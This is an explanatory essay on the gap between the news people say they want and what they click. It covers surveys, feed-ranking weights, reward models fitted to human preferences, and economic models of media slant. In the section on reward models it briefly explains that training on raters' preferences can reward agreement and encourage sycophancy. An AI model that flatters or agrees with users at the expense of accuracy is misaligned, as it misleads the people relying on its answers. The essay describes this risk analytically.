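# Stated and Revealed Demand for Balanced Information, and What It Means for Models Trained on Human Preferences

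## What are stated and revealed demand, and how do they become training data?

Stated demand is what people say they want when asked, for instance in a survey. Revealed demand is what their choices suggest they want, based on the articles they open, the minutes they spend and the subscriptions they buy. The two can differ for news and political information. This difference now matters to engineers as well as editors, because companies train feeds and chatbots on records of what people chose, liked or rated.

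Ana, a hypothetical reader, supports rent control. On Monday, a pollster asks her how the news should cover the rent-control measure on her city's ballot, and she says she wants to hear both sides. On Tuesday, she sees two headlines on her phone, one for an article on the best arguments for and against the measure and one claiming that landlords are lying about it again. She opens the second. By Wednesday, she has forgotten most of it and wishes she had read the other article.

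Her answer on Monday is her stated preference, and her tap on Tuesday is her revealed preference. Nobody recorded her momentary want, which is what drew her when she chose, or her considered want, which is what she would endorse if she knew the facts and had time to think. Her regret on Wednesday is a clue to her considered want. If she keeps choosing like-minded content (content that supports her political views) more often than opposing content, researchers call this selective exposure.

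Stated and revealed demand are two kinds of evidence about what people want, and either kind can reflect a momentary want or a considered one. Ana may have said "both sides" in half a second because it is the respectable thing to tell a pollster. *News Consumption in the Digital Age* (Capozza, Haaland and colleagues, 2026), a review of the economics of news, lists framing effects and the wish to look good among the known weaknesses of survey answers. And if Ana spends an evening comparing two newspapers before paying for a year of one, her purchase reveals a considered preference.

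Experiments that compare stated and revealed preferences sometimes also vary how much time people have to think. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) studied American social media users aged 18 to 24. To measure revealed preference, they gave each participant one minute with a mock feed of eight posts, a visible timer and an instruction to react instinctively. To measure stated preference, they had participants divide ten coins among eight other posts, without time pressure, according to how much similar content they would like in an ideal feed. Participants gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources, but their engagement (such as clicks, replies, shares and time spent) showed no such preference. This gap could arise because people act differently from how they say they would, or because they choose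 differently when rushed. The study also doesn't measure how common such gaps are, since the researchers screened out the four respondents who had none and ended with a sample of 20.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, illustrate the inner conflict with a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. If the host refills the bowl, the guest may enjoy having more, or may have been hoping that someone would move the bowl away. They model the person as having an impulsive self and a thoughtful one, and treat the thoughtful self's preferences as the person's actual preferences, though one can accept the split without accepting that assumption.

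### Three meanings of "balance"

Ana's request for both sides is ambiguous. She may want balanced content in the strict sense, meaning a single article that presents the main sides of the dispute fairly, with the tenants' case and the landlords' case each in a form its own supporters would recognise. She may want content without opinion, such as an article that only explains how large a rent increase the measure would allow and which flats it covers. Or she may want a mix of partisan sources, such as a left-wing column and a right-wing column, neither of which is fair to the other side.

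An article can have one of these qualities without the others, but people confuse them because they all sound like the opposite of slant, the political leaning of an outlet, article or answer. Capozza and colleagues describe a news app with a "Facts Only" option that strips opinion out of an article. A reader who picks it gets fewer arguments, but not necessarily more sides. A reporter can also slant an opinion-free article by choosing which facts to include.

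Measures of balance can confuse a neutral feed with a mixed one. Kim and colleagues scored each post −1 if its source favoured the Democrats, +1 if it favoured the Republicans and 0 if it was neutral, then averaged the scores at the top of each feed. An average of zero could describe eight neutral posts or four partisan posts from each side, so they added a measure of mixing that runs from 0, for a feed with one ideology, to 1, for an even mix. In their study, a feed ranked purely by engagement came out as fairly mixed because they had filled the pool with posts from both parties. A mixed feed may therefore reflect which posts were available rather than users' taste for variety.

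Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, measured how widely users of a news app ranged across topic categories and publishers, but cautioned that covering many categories does not imply encountering many viewpoints. Someone can read about sport, business and city politics and meet the same political angle throughout.

A single chatbot answer can be two-sided or free of opinion, but a mixed information diet requires several answers or sources.

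### From a click to a ranking

Print newspaper publishers knew how many copies they sold but very little about which articles attracted buyers. Online outlets see each click, and according to Capozza and colleagues, Google News began using readers' click histories to personalize recommendations in 2007.

A recommender is the software that decides what a feed shows. It logs that it offered Ana the landlord story and the for-and-against story on Tuesday, and that she opened only the first. Nobody asks her, then or later, whether she was glad she opened it. Engineers train a statistical model on many such records to predict the probability that a given reader will click a given item. The recommender then uses these predictions to rank items for Ana's next visit, putting those she is most likely to click at the top.

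Large feeds use models that predict several behaviours at once. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) explains that X's models estimate the probability of each kind of engagement with a post, and that the post's score is a weighted sum of those estimates. In the system X made public in 2023, the weights included 0.5 for a like, 1.0 for a repost and 13.5 for a reply, according to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026).

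Some invented probabilities show how much those weights matter. Suppose a calm post has a 30 percent chance of a like from Ana, a 2 percent chance of a repost and a 1 percent chance of a reply. Its score is 0.15 + 0.02 + 0.135 = 0.305. A provocative post has chances of 5, 1 and 3 percent, which gives 0.025 + 0.01 + 0.405 = 0.44, so it ranks higher. In August 2026 X published weights that cut the reply weight from 13.5 to 5.0. With the other two weights held fixed, the calm post now scores 0.22 and the provocative one 0.185, so the calm post ranks higher. The order changed because the company gave replies less weight, while Ana's predicted behaviour stayed the same. Every feed that combines signals depends on some decision of this kind.

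Park's click logs also record only that a reader opened an article, not how long they stayed or whether they finished. Clicks depend partly on which articles the app showed and where it placed them. Park audited six months of logs with 17,512 clicks. Where the logs allowed a comparison, the day's recommendation list included the clicked article 11.29 percent of the time, compared with 9.13 percent for a baseline drawn from the same day's candidate articles. Many clicks came from other parts of the app. Park concludes that stated interests, logged recommendations and clicks each carry distinct information, and that none can substitute for another.

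When a system treats a reaction as a request for more, a single reaction can lead it to show people content they don't want. One participant in Kim and colleagues' study recalled liking one conspiracy-theory post and then being flooded with similar posts they had not wanted.

### From a comparison to a chatbot

A program that learns to play chess can train on wins and losses, but nothing in a conversation marks an answer as good. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, call this the problem of the missing reward. Developers therefore have to construct the reward from human data.

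Developers usually train models on human preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the method into three steps. First, developers train a language model that can follow users' questions. Second, they collect preference data (records of which outputs people chose, rated higher or reacted to) and use it to fit a reward model, which predicts how much people will favour an output. Third, they train the language model further so that its answers score well with the reward model.

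Suppose Ana, a part-time rater, sees the question "Should my city adopt rent control?" and two answers. Answer A presents the case for and against rent control, while answer B argues for it. She picks one. The form may also let her rate how strongly she prefers it on a five- or eight-point scale, but Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce this rating to a win or loss before training. The winning answer can still be incorrect, because she only has to prefer it to the other one.

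The reward model reads a question and an answer and produces one number, r. To connect those numbers to choices, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It assumes that each option has a hidden positive strength, and that the probability of a judge picking A over B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If the strength is written as e raised to the power r, dividing top and bottom by A's strength gives:

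P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the reward model gives the two-sided answer (A) a score of 1.2 and the one-sided answer (B) a score of 2.2, the difference r(A) − r(B) is −1. The formula then gives 1 / (1 + e), or about 0.27, so the model predicts that raters will choose the two-sided answer about 27% of the time. Equal scores would give 50%. Adding ten points to both scores would not change the prediction, because the formula uses only the difference between them.

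Fitting the model means adjusting its scores until its predictions match the raters' choices. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. If Ana picks B, which the model rated more likely, the penalty is 0.31, whereas picking A gives a penalty of 1.31 and the training step moves the scores further. The best-fitting gap between the two scores is the logarithm of the number of raters who picked B divided by the number who picked A. When 73 raters in 100 pick B, that is the logarithm of 73/27, which is almost exactly 1.

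The equation is the binary logit model that economists use to describe choice, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out. A reward model is therefore a revealed-preference estimate in a fairly literal sense, with raters in place of shoppers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) interprets the score as representing whatever aspects of the answer the rater was using. Raters might favour B because it is clearer or because it agrees with them, and a single comparison doesn't show which. If agreement is the reason, training on the score can encourage sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

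In the last step, the language model writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Raters don't need to look at these answers. Developers usually add a penalty that limits how far the model drifts from its starting point.

Companies can also learn from users directly. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model trained on the hearts that users of Meta's chatbot can add to a message by pressing and holding it. About 0.1 percent of messages receive one. The researchers labelled each answer 1 if it had a heart and 0 if it did not, so an answer that satisfied a user who left no heart got the same label as one that annoyed a user. They assembled a million examples, raised the share with hearts to 10 percent so that the model would see enough of them, and trained it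 to predict the probability of a heart. The model does not need a second answer for comparison.

To steer the chatbot, Han and colleagues combined hearts with reward models for helpfulness and safety, which were built on annotators' comparisons and weighted 0.7 and 0.3. They then tried weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 for the hearts, much as X chooses how much a reply counts. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes another production system, which predicts whether a user will continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up and uses those predictions as extra scores when it ranks candidate answers.

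### The signals, from least to most deliberate

Six signals account for most of what researchers and companies record about demand. The table orders them roughly by how much thought each requires from the person giving it.

| Signal | What the person does | What the record holds |
|---|---|---|
| Dwell time | Stays on an item, without making any separate decision | Seconds or minutes |
| Click | Picks an item from a list, often in passing | Opened or not opened |
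| Thumbs-up or heart | Reacts to something already on the screen, if they bother | A positive or negative label, for a small share of items |
| Paid comparison | Reads two answers under written instructions and picks one | A winner and a loser |
| Survey answer | Answers a question about what they want or value | A rating, a ranking or a few words |
| Subscription | Decides to pay, renew or cancel | A transaction |

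This order is only approximate. Capozza and colleagues also rank signals by how much deliberation they require. They classify paywall and renewal decisions as deliberate, but add that automatic billing and the hassle of cancelling can keep people subscribed without any decision. A rater who reads two long answers may think harder than a respondent who ticks a box, and a respondent who divides ten coins has to make trade-offs that ticking a box doesn't require.

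Paid comparisons also differ from the other data in whose wants they record. The rater follows a developer's guidelines to judge an answer to someone else's question. Han and colleagues doubted that such judgments match everyday users' priorities, so they turned to users' own reactions.

The table lists these kinds of data roughly from scarcest to most plentiful. Ordinary use generates large numbers of clicks and hours of viewing time. Surveys cost money, reach a small, selected group of users, and return results too late to adjust a feed in real time.

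## Do people want balanced news, judging by their words and by their choices?

In surveys, more people say they prefer neutral news than news that agrees with them. For its 2026 *Digital News Report*, the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford asked almost 100,000 people in 48 markets which kind of news source they prefer. According to the institute's *Can public demand for impartial news survive platforms and polarisation?*, 45 percent chose sources without a particular point of view, 22 percent chose sources that share their point of view, and 15 percent chose sources that challenge it. Respondents could also say that they didn't know.

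In 24 markets, half or more of the public said they preferred sources without a point of view, but in seven markets the most common answer was like-minded sources. Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, a co-author of the report, gives South Africa, Nigeria, Mexico and Thailand as examples on the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026). The answers changed little between 2020 and 2026. The share choosing like-minded sources fell by four points, and the share answering "don't know" rose from 14 to 19 percent. About a fifth of people therefore state no preference to compare with their behaviour.

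Since pollsters first asked in 2004, most Americans have said they prefer political news without a particular point of view. In Pew Research Center's *Bias Perceived in News Coverage* (2012), 68 percent said so, while 23 percent preferred sources that shared their view. Surveys have also asked about other kinds of balance. In Pew Research Center's *U.S. journalists differ from the public in their views of 'bothsidesism'*, 76 percent of Americans said journalists should always strive to give all sides equal coverage. In *How Americans View Journalists in the Digital Age*, Eddy, Lipka and colleagues (2025) asked 9,397 adults whether the people they get news from should express personal opinions about current events. Eight percent said they definitely should, and 49 percent said they probably or definitely should not.

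Different question wording can make people look much more partisan. The American Press Institute found that nearly 80 percent of Americans aged 13 and over consider it at least somewhat important to get news that aligns with their values or views. Yet *Fact-Check the News You're Getting, Question Major Media Reports, Americans Agree* (2026), an article on the conservative site NewsBusters, describes a Pew survey in which 88 percent called it important to get news from differing political views. If both figures held for the same population, at least about two-thirds of people would consider both important. People can call both important without ranking them, so questions that make them choose between the two are a better measure of their priorities.

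### Why the answers may mislead

Questions about impartial news are prone to social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make one look good, because many people regard impartiality as a norm. The Reuters Institute asked people what kind of news they preferred and, right afterward, what kind others in society should mainly get. The shares choosing impartial sources for themselves and for others were almost perfectly correlated. The institute concludes that people sincerely hold the norm and apply it to themselves. But the same pattern would appear if many respondents had given the socially approved answer to both questions, and the institute concedes that some may have adjusted their second answer to match their first.

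People also misreport what they read and watch because they forget or guess. *The Immensely Inflated News Audience* (Prior, 2009) compared survey answers with Nielsen's audience measurements and found that Americans overstated their viewing of network news about threefold on average. People who are wrong about how much news they watch may also be wrong about which kind they usually choose.

The wish to express an identity can push answers the other way. Wittenberg, Baum and colleagues (2023) warn in *Media Measurement Matters* that people may say they prefer a partisan outlet they rarely visit, because naming it expresses their politics. Surveys may therefore overstate demand for balanced news when they ask about impartiality in general, and demand for partisan news when they ask about named channels.

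Some answers that look false are sincere. Nielsen points out that people who say they want sources without a point of view may rely on outlets that others would call partisan but that seem neutral to them. Fox News, for example, used to market itself as "fair and balanced". One woman in a focus group run by Eddy and colleagues was more candid than most people, or more self-aware. Asked when a news source may give its opinion, she laughed and replied, "When they agree with my politics."

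### What people choose

In *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance* (1957), the psychologist Leon Festinger proposed that people feel discomfort, or dissonance, when their beliefs or actions conflict. For example, someone who has just bought a car feels dissonance when they read about its faults. Festinger predicted that people would seek information that reduces dissonance and avoid information that increases it. Early experiments gave mixed results. In *Selective Exposure to Information* (1967), Sears and Freedman found little evidence that people generally prefer information that supports their views. They suggested that audiences often lean one way simply because the information around them is agreeable.

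Later experiments point to a moderate preference for supportive information. *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, 2009) combined 91 studies with nearly 8,000 participants, who chose between information that supported their attitudes, beliefs or behaviour and information that challenged them. The average preference for supportive information was about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.36). A standard conversion (e raised to the power dπ/√3) gives odds of about 1.9 to 1, which means choosing the supportive item about 66 times in 100 when offered one of each. The preference was weaker when people held their views with little conviction, and it reversed when the challenging information helped them with a task at hand.

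Participants in laboratory studies know they are being watched, whereas *Exposure to Ideologically Diverse News and Opinion on Facebook* (Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, 2015) used logs of 10.1 million American users who had stated their ideology on their profiles. After adjusting for links' positions in the feed, the study estimated that conservatives were 17 percent less likely to click opposing links than the links' share of the feed would predict, and liberals 6 percent less likely. Friendships mattered more for liberals. If they had received news from random users, about 45 percent of it would have been opposing, compared with 24 percent of what their friends shared. For conservatives, the figures were 40 and 35 percent. People rarely choose friends for the news links they post, so this filtering is weak evidence of their taste in news.

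Google Search users also chose more partisan news than the search engine showed them. In *Users Choose to Engage With More Partisan News Than They Are Exposed to on Google Search* (Robertson, Green and colleagues, 2023), volunteers installed a browser extension during the 2018 and 2020 American election seasons. It recorded the search results they saw, the results they clicked and the other sites they visited. Partisans saw fairly similar sources in their results, but the news they clicked and visited matched their party more closely.

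People click on news for reasons besides agreeing with it. In *Gaffe Appeal*, Ryan and Brader (2015) ran a field experiment with Facebook advertisements that offered election news about either policy or candidates' gaffes. They argue that their results help explain why campaign coverage dwells on gaffes rather than policy differences. Someone who clicks on a story about the opposing candidate's gaffe may be motivated by partisanship, a taste for embarrassing stories, or both.

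*A Unified Choice Model of News Selection* (D'Ignazi, Starnini and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment that jointly estimated how an article's politics, place in a list and popularity affect whether people choose it. The researchers recruited Americans online, with quotas for party and gender. On each of four topics, including immigration and vaccination, each participant chose one article from a ranked list of ten. All ten covered the same event, with two articles from each of five political positions. Each article carried a left, center or right label but no outlet name. In March, 166 people saw the lists without likes or shares. In September, another 204 saw them with both. The researchers randomized the order of the articles and, in September, the like and share counts.

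Their model gives each article a utility U and turns the ten utilities into probabilities:

U = α + β(10 − rank) + γ ln(count)

P(article is clicked) = exp(U) / (sum of exp(U) over all ten articles)

Here α measures how much readers with a given political stance like articles with a given stance, β measures how much a higher position attracts them, and γ measures how much a larger displayed count attracts them. With only two articles, the second line becomes the Bradley–Terry formula that developers use to fit reward models. If β were 0.1, an article at the top of the list would be about 2.5 times (e^0.9) as likely to get the click as an identical one at the bottom.

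If people clicked at random, each position would get 10 percent of the clicks. The top article got 17.8 percent and the bottom one 7.8 percent. The gap was wider between articles with the highest like counts, which got 21 percent, and those with the lowest, which got 7.2 percent. Like counts alone predicted new participants' clicks better than political stance or position alone, and the three together predicted best. Stance improved the model's fit overall but not significantly for immigration.

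This doesn't prove that readers care more about popularity than politics, because the researchers made differences in likes obvious by varying the counts from a few to thousands. Modeling stance also took 20 parameters, compared with one for likes, so with only 816 clicks in the September experiment, the predictions based on stance were noisier. But because the researchers randomized positions on the page and like counts, the experiment does show that both cause clicks. Anyone who infers political taste from a click log without accounting for position and likes will mistake some of the page's influence for the reader's preference.

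### Seeking agreement and avoiding disagreement

Festinger predicted that people seek agreement and avoid disagreement, but many studies cannot separate the two. If Ana opens a like-minded article and skips an opposing one, she may have been drawn to the first or put off by the second. To tell which, a study needs to offer neutral articles too. Ana is seeking agreement if she picks like-minded articles more often than neutral ones, and avoiding disagreement if she picks opposing articles less often than neutral ones.

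Garrett (2009), in *Echo Chambers Online?*, tracked how 727 readers of two partisan news sites, one left-wing and one right-wing, chose among stories. Readers were more likely to open a story if they expected it to support their views, but only marginally less likely to open one they expected to challenge them. The study found no sign that readers abandoned challenging stories once they had opened them. Wittenberg and colleagues, reviewing several studies of browsing records, similarly report that people often read politically aligned sites but also regularly visit mainstream, centrist and even opposing ones.

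Most of the evidence for avoidance concerns sources that people know are on the other side. In *When Unfamiliarity Breeds Contempt*, Peterson and Kagalwala linked surveys to browsing data and found that Americans are hostile to the other party's news outlets but rarely encounter them. Capozza and colleagues describe an experiment by Chopra, Haaland and Roth (2024) that varied what people believed about an outlet's bias. People wanted the outlet less if they believed it was biased against their side, but not if they believed it favoured their side. Capozza and colleagues also cite Spanish audience data showing that viewers increasingly avoid coverage favourable to the opposing party as an election campaign goes on.

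There is therefore stronger evidence that people seek out news they agree with in everyday reading than that they avoid news they disagree with. Avoidance appears when a source has a known allegiance or a campaign raises the stakes. People could do either for comfort or because they trust their own side's reporting more.

A study that offers only a like-minded and an opposing article can also understate people's interest in balance. A reader who would prefer a neutral article but has to choose between these two may pick the like-minded one every time. The same reader could truthfully tell the Reuters Institute that they prefer sources without a point of view.

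### Asking and observing the same people

The best test compares what people say with what the same people do. In February 2018, Wittenberg and colleagues asked 3,513 American adults whether they preferred Fox News (conservative), MSNBC (liberal) or the Food Network (entertainment), and compared the answers with the news sites those people had visited in the previous month. The participants were recruited by comScore, a media analytics company whose panelists agree to have software log their browsing. The researchers measured each site's slant with scores that Bakshy and colleagues had calculated from the ideology of the Facebook users who shared its links. The scores run from about −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), with MSNBC at −0.81, Yahoo News at 0.05 and Fox News at 0.78.

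People who preferred Fox News visited more conservative sites on average than people who preferred MSNBC, but the two groups' reading overlapped considerably. The researchers compared the distribution of slant in each group's browsing on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical distributions). The overlap was 0.64 for individual visits and 0.59 for each person's average slant. Only 64 percent of the people with the most conservative browsing said they preferred Fox News, and 66 percent of those with the most liberal browsing said they preferred MSNBC.

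In this study, people's stated preferences were more partisan than their browsing, the opposite of the common complaint that people ask for balanced news but click on slanted news. This was partly because the question had no centrist option, so someone who mostly read Yahoo News had to choose a partisan channel or a cooking channel.

Later in the survey, half of the respondents chose which of the three sources to read, and the vast majority chose the one they had named. A researcher who checked only these choices would have thought the stated preferences more reliable than they were.

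The choice of measure also changed what the researchers concluded about persuasion. The other half of the respondents read articles from a randomly assigned source. Those who said they preferred a partisan channel seemed open to persuasion by the opposing one, but those with the most partisan browsing habits changed little, and mostly in response to outlets on their own side. The articles were about education policy. In MIT's *In online news, do mouse clicks speak louder than words?* (2023), Wittenberg suggests that researchers should also test more polarized issues.

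Studies of tone also find a gap between the news people say they want and the news they choose. *Consumer Demand for Cynical and Negative News Frames* (Trussler and Soroka, 2013) reports a laboratory experiment at McGill University in which participants chose news stories and answered a survey about the news they wanted. To limit social desirability bias, the researchers led participants to believe that the study was not about their choice of stories. Participants tended to choose negative stories and stories about political strategy, such as who is ahead and who has outmanoeuvred whom, even when they said they wanted less of both. People interested in politics had a stronger preference for negative stories.

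Headline tests on real readers support the finding that people choose negative news. Capozza and colleagues cite randomized experiments in which each additional negative word in a headline raised the click-through rate by 2.3 percent. But negativity is different from slant, since a grim report on a housing shortage can still treat tenants and landlords fairly. Trussler and Soroka's result is therefore good evidence that people can misdescribe their taste in news, but only indirect evidence about their demand for balance.

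Bursztyn, Rao and colleagues (2023) found that viewers across the political spectrum chose opinion programmes over straight news even when offered meaningful rewards for learning objective facts. Many people who tell pollsters they don't want opinions from their news providers may enjoy them from someone they think of as a commentator. Participants in Eddy and colleagues' focus groups often drew that distinction, expecting "just the facts" from journalists while giving podcasters and influencers more leeway.

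### How large is the gap?

No study gives the gap between words and choices as a single percentage, and it can't be calculated from the figures above. The 22 percent who prefer like-minded sources are a share of people, while the 66 in 100 from the meta-analysis is a share of choices between two items, with no neutral option. The evidence suggests that people lean moderately towards like-minded content but also read other things. They consistently choose more negative news than they say they want, but whether they also choose more partisan news than they say they want depends on the question.

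Part of the apparent gap between what people say and what they choose can arise even when everyone's choices match their words. The Reuters Institute found that people who prefer like-minded sources are more likely to share and comment on news, to read it many times a day and to pay for it online. If 45 people who want neutral news each post one comment a week, and 22 who want like-minded news each post three, the smaller group writes 66 comments and the larger one 45. An editor who counted comments would conclude that readers mostly want like-minded news, even though most of them had truthfully told a pollster that they want neutral news.

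Measurement error could account for much of the remaining gap between what people say and what they choose. Random errors in two measures make them look less related than they are. In the standard formula, the observed correlation equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities, where reliability is the share of a measure's variation that isn't noise. If people's words and choices agreed perfectly, but a single survey question had a reliability of 0.5 and a month of browsing had one of 0.6, the observed correlation would be √0.3, or about 0.55. A researcher might then report a large gap where none existed.

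Those reliabilities are invented, but the browsing data have large known errors. Wittenberg and colleagues mostly captured desktop browsing, so they missed television, print and most reading on phones. They also gave every page on a site the same slant. A study of the 100 most-visited American news outlets, cited by Capozza and colleagues, found that about 67 percent of the variation in articles' slant was within outlets. Two people who visit the same newspaper's site can therefore read articles with quite different slants, but a measure based on sites would count their choices as identical.

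Random error shifts people's choices in both directions, so it would not by itself make laboratory participants favour supportive information across 91 studies or make negative headlines get more clicks. A systematic influence, such as a feed that puts like-minded stories at the top, could create a consistent tilt. That explanation is weaker for the Facebook result, because Bakshy and colleagues adjusted for a story's position in the feed, and weaker still for the headline tests, where each reader saw a randomly chosen headline.

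## Do people choose like-minded news for comfort or because they trust it?

Ana may open the story about lying landlords because she likes being told she is right. Or she may be trying to learn something, because she thinks this outlet usually reports accurately on rent control. The click log would look the same in either case.

Either comfort or trust could explain how audiences react when an outlet changes its politics. Capozza and colleagues describe a study by Durante and Knight (2012) of Italian public television, which shifted to the right after the 2001 election. Right-leaning viewers watched the public channels more, and some left-leaning viewers moved to a public channel that the left still controlled. People would do this whether they enjoyed agreement or wanted the truth and thought their own side told it. Economists have a formal model of each kind of reader.

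### Readers who enjoy agreement

In *The Market for News*, Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005) assume that readers like to see their beliefs confirmed and that newspapers can slant a story without printing anything false. For example, if official figures show unemployment rising from 6.1 to 6.3 percent, one paper might run the headline "Recession Fears Grow", quote a gloomy economist and leave out the earlier rate. Another might run "Turnaround in Sight", quote a cheerful strategist and mention the rise of 0.2 percentage points but not the rate itself.

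In the model, a newspaper receives data d, adds a slant s and prints n = d + s. A reader with belief b who pays a price P gets utility

U = ū − χs² − φ(n − b)² − P

Here ū is the basic value of reading a paper, χ measures how much the reader dislikes slant, and φ measures how much they dislike news that conflicts with their belief. A reader with φ = 0 wants only accuracy. For everyone else, the most satisfying report is a weighted average of the data and the belief:

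n = (χd + φb) / (χ + φ)

Suppose a study scores the effect of rent control on tenants at 2, on a scale where higher numbers mean more benefit, and Ana believes the score should be 8. If she weighs slant and disagreement equally (χ = φ = 1), she prefers a newspaper that reports 5. The total penalty is then 3² + 3² = 18, compared with 6² = 36 for a report of 2, all from disagreement, or for a report of 8, all from slant. If she disliked slant three times as much (χ = 3), she would prefer a report of 3.5.

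Ana dislikes slant in both cases. She can therefore tell a pollster, truthfully, that she values accuracy, and then buy a slanted paper.

Competition doesn't remove the slant. If all readers share a belief, a second newspaper lowers the price without changing the slant. If readers' beliefs are spread evenly on either side of the centre, two competing papers slant towards points 1.5 times as far from the centre as the most extreme readers' beliefs, because papers that differ more can charge more. For this reason, Mullainathan and Shleifer warn against inferring readers' beliefs from media bias. They also note that a conscientious reader can buy both papers and find in each the facts that the other leaves out.

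### Readers who want only accuracy

In *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006), Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro model readers who get no pleasure from reading news that agrees with them. These readers usually can't check a story, so they judge an outlet partly by how plausible they find its reports. Similarly, most people would conclude that a thermometer was broken if it showed 35°C on a snowy morning.

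Suppose Ana is 80 percent sure that rent control helps tenants. She comes across a new outlet and thinks there is a 50 percent chance it is careful. A careful outlet reports the right answer 90 percent of the time, and a careless one does so half the time. The outlet reports that rent control helps tenants.

A careful outlet would report this if Ana is right and the outlet makes no mistake, or if she is wrong and it does. By her lights, the probability is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. A careless outlet would report it with probability 0.5. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

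P(careful, given that it agreed) = (0.5 × 0.74) / (0.5 × 0.74 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.60

Had the outlet reported that rent control harms tenants, the 0.74 would have been 0.26, and her trust would have fallen to about 0.34.

The effect builds up over repeated reports. Suppose Ana reads five reports from an outlet, each on a separate question, and is 80 percent sure of her view on each question. Her trust in the outlet ends at 88 percent if it agrees with her every time, and at 4 percent if it never does. If it agrees four times out of five, which is how often she expects to be right, her trust ends at only 71 percent. An editor who wants Ana's trust therefore has a reason to slant stories towards her existing beliefs, even though she would prefer otherwise. Ben, who is 80 percent sure of the opposite view on all five questions, would read the same reports and trust the outlet that Ana dismisses.

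Ana reasons logically here, although she ignores the possibility that an outlet is flattering her. Learning the truth would correct her. If the city adopted rent control and she saw that it harmed tenants, her trust in an outlet that had predicted harm would rise from 50 to 64 percent, and her trust in one that had predicted a benefit would fall to 17 percent.

Capozza and colleagues describe surveys by Angelucci and Prat (2024), who showed 15,000 Americans a true and a fabricated version of major political stories. Forty-seven percent confidently picked the true version, 3 percent confidently picked the fabricated one, and the rest were unsure. Those who were unsure might judge a story by how plausible it seems. But whether a story suited a person's party affected their answers much less than their socioeconomic position did, so readers may rely on their politics less than Ana does in the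 example.

### Why the motive matters

Suppose someone replaced Ana's usual outlet with a more accurate one that often disagrees with her. If she reads for agreement, she loses something she values, and the gain in accuracy may not make up for it. If she reads for accuracy, she gets what she wanted, even if she doesn't realise it. Her click on a like-minded story therefore reflects satisfaction if she wants agreement, but a mistake if she wants accuracy. This is why Capozza and colleagues say the two explanations have opposite implications for welfare.

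A reader who enjoys agreement may still wish, on reflection, that they read something else, and a reader who trusts a like-minded outlet may be right to trust it. Researchers can still test the two explanations against each other. Good evidence that an outlet leaves out important facts should put off anyone who wants accuracy, whichever side the omission favours. Someone who enjoys agreement should mind much less when the omission favours their own side.

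### Telling readers that an outlet is slanted

Chopra, Haaland and Roth (2024), in *The Demand for News*, ran this test on about 5,000 Americans who had voted for Joe Biden or Donald Trump in 2020. They told participants that the Congressional Budget Office, which gives Congress nonpartisan estimates, had studied a Democratic bill for a $15 minimum wage. The office expected the bill to lift 900,000 people out of poverty and eliminate 1.4 million jobs. The *Boston Herald* had published one article that gave only the jobs figure and another that gave both. The researchers told each participant about one of these articles, chosen at random, without mentioning bias.

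They then offered everyone a free weekly newsletter, for a month, with the *Herald*'s top three articles on economic policy. A second experiment reversed the politics, using a Republican health plan that would cut the deficit by over $100 billion and leave over 20 million more people uninsured. The slanted *Herald* article gave only the figure for the uninsured. The researchers picked the *Herald* because it had covered the same official reports in both ways and because few people had firm views about it. Only 3.1 percent of participants had read it in the past year.

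The table compares people who heard about a slanted article with people who heard about the balanced one.

| Voters | Slant of the article | Change in perceived accuracy (standard deviations) | Sign-ups after the balanced article | Change in sign-ups (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden | Right | −0.90 | 18.1% | −8.6 |
| Biden | Left | −0.72 | 18.9% | −2.6 (not significant) |
| Trump | Left | −0.54 | 19.1% | −5.2 |
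| Trump | Right | −0.17 | 16.2% | +0.5 (not significant) |

Chopra and colleagues conclude that people trade off accuracy against agreement with their own views. Sign-ups should have fallen in all four rows if people cared only about accuracy, and risen when the slant favoured their side if they cared only about agreement.

The evidence that something besides accuracy matters is stronger for Biden voters than for Trump voters. A rough calculation from the table assumes that only accuracy matters and that sign-ups fall in proportion to the drop in perceived accuracy. Among Biden voters, right-wing slant reduced perceived accuracy by 0.90 standard deviations and sign-ups by 8.6 points, or about 9.5 points per standard deviation. At that rate, left-wing slant should have reduced their sign-ups by about 6.9 points. The actual drop was 2.6 points, and 6.9 lies just outside the 95 percent confidence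 interval, so something besides accuracy probably kept Biden voters interested.

The same calculation for Trump voters predicts a loss of 1.6 points from right-wing slant. The researchers found a gain of 0.5, with an interval from a loss of 3.6 to a gain of 4.5, which includes the prediction. Trump voters may not have reacted to the right-wing slant simply because they thought it barely reduced the *Herald*'s accuracy.

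Chopra and colleagues weigh the motives more carefully with a model in which a person signs up if

ū + α × (perceived accuracy) + β × (perceived slant towards their side) + ε

is at least zero, where ε stands for everything else that affects the decision. People who already like a newspaper may rate it as accurate for that reason. To avoid mistaking this for a taste for accuracy, the researchers used only the changes in perception that came from the random assignment.

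The researchers estimate a weight of 0.241 on perceived accuracy (α) and 0.345 on perceived agreement (β), with both perceptions measured in standard deviations. Accuracy therefore gets 41 percent of the total weight. They describe the two motives as about equally important, but the standard error is 11 points, so the 95 percent interval runs from roughly 19 to 63 percent. At the lower end, agreement would matter about four times as much as accuracy.

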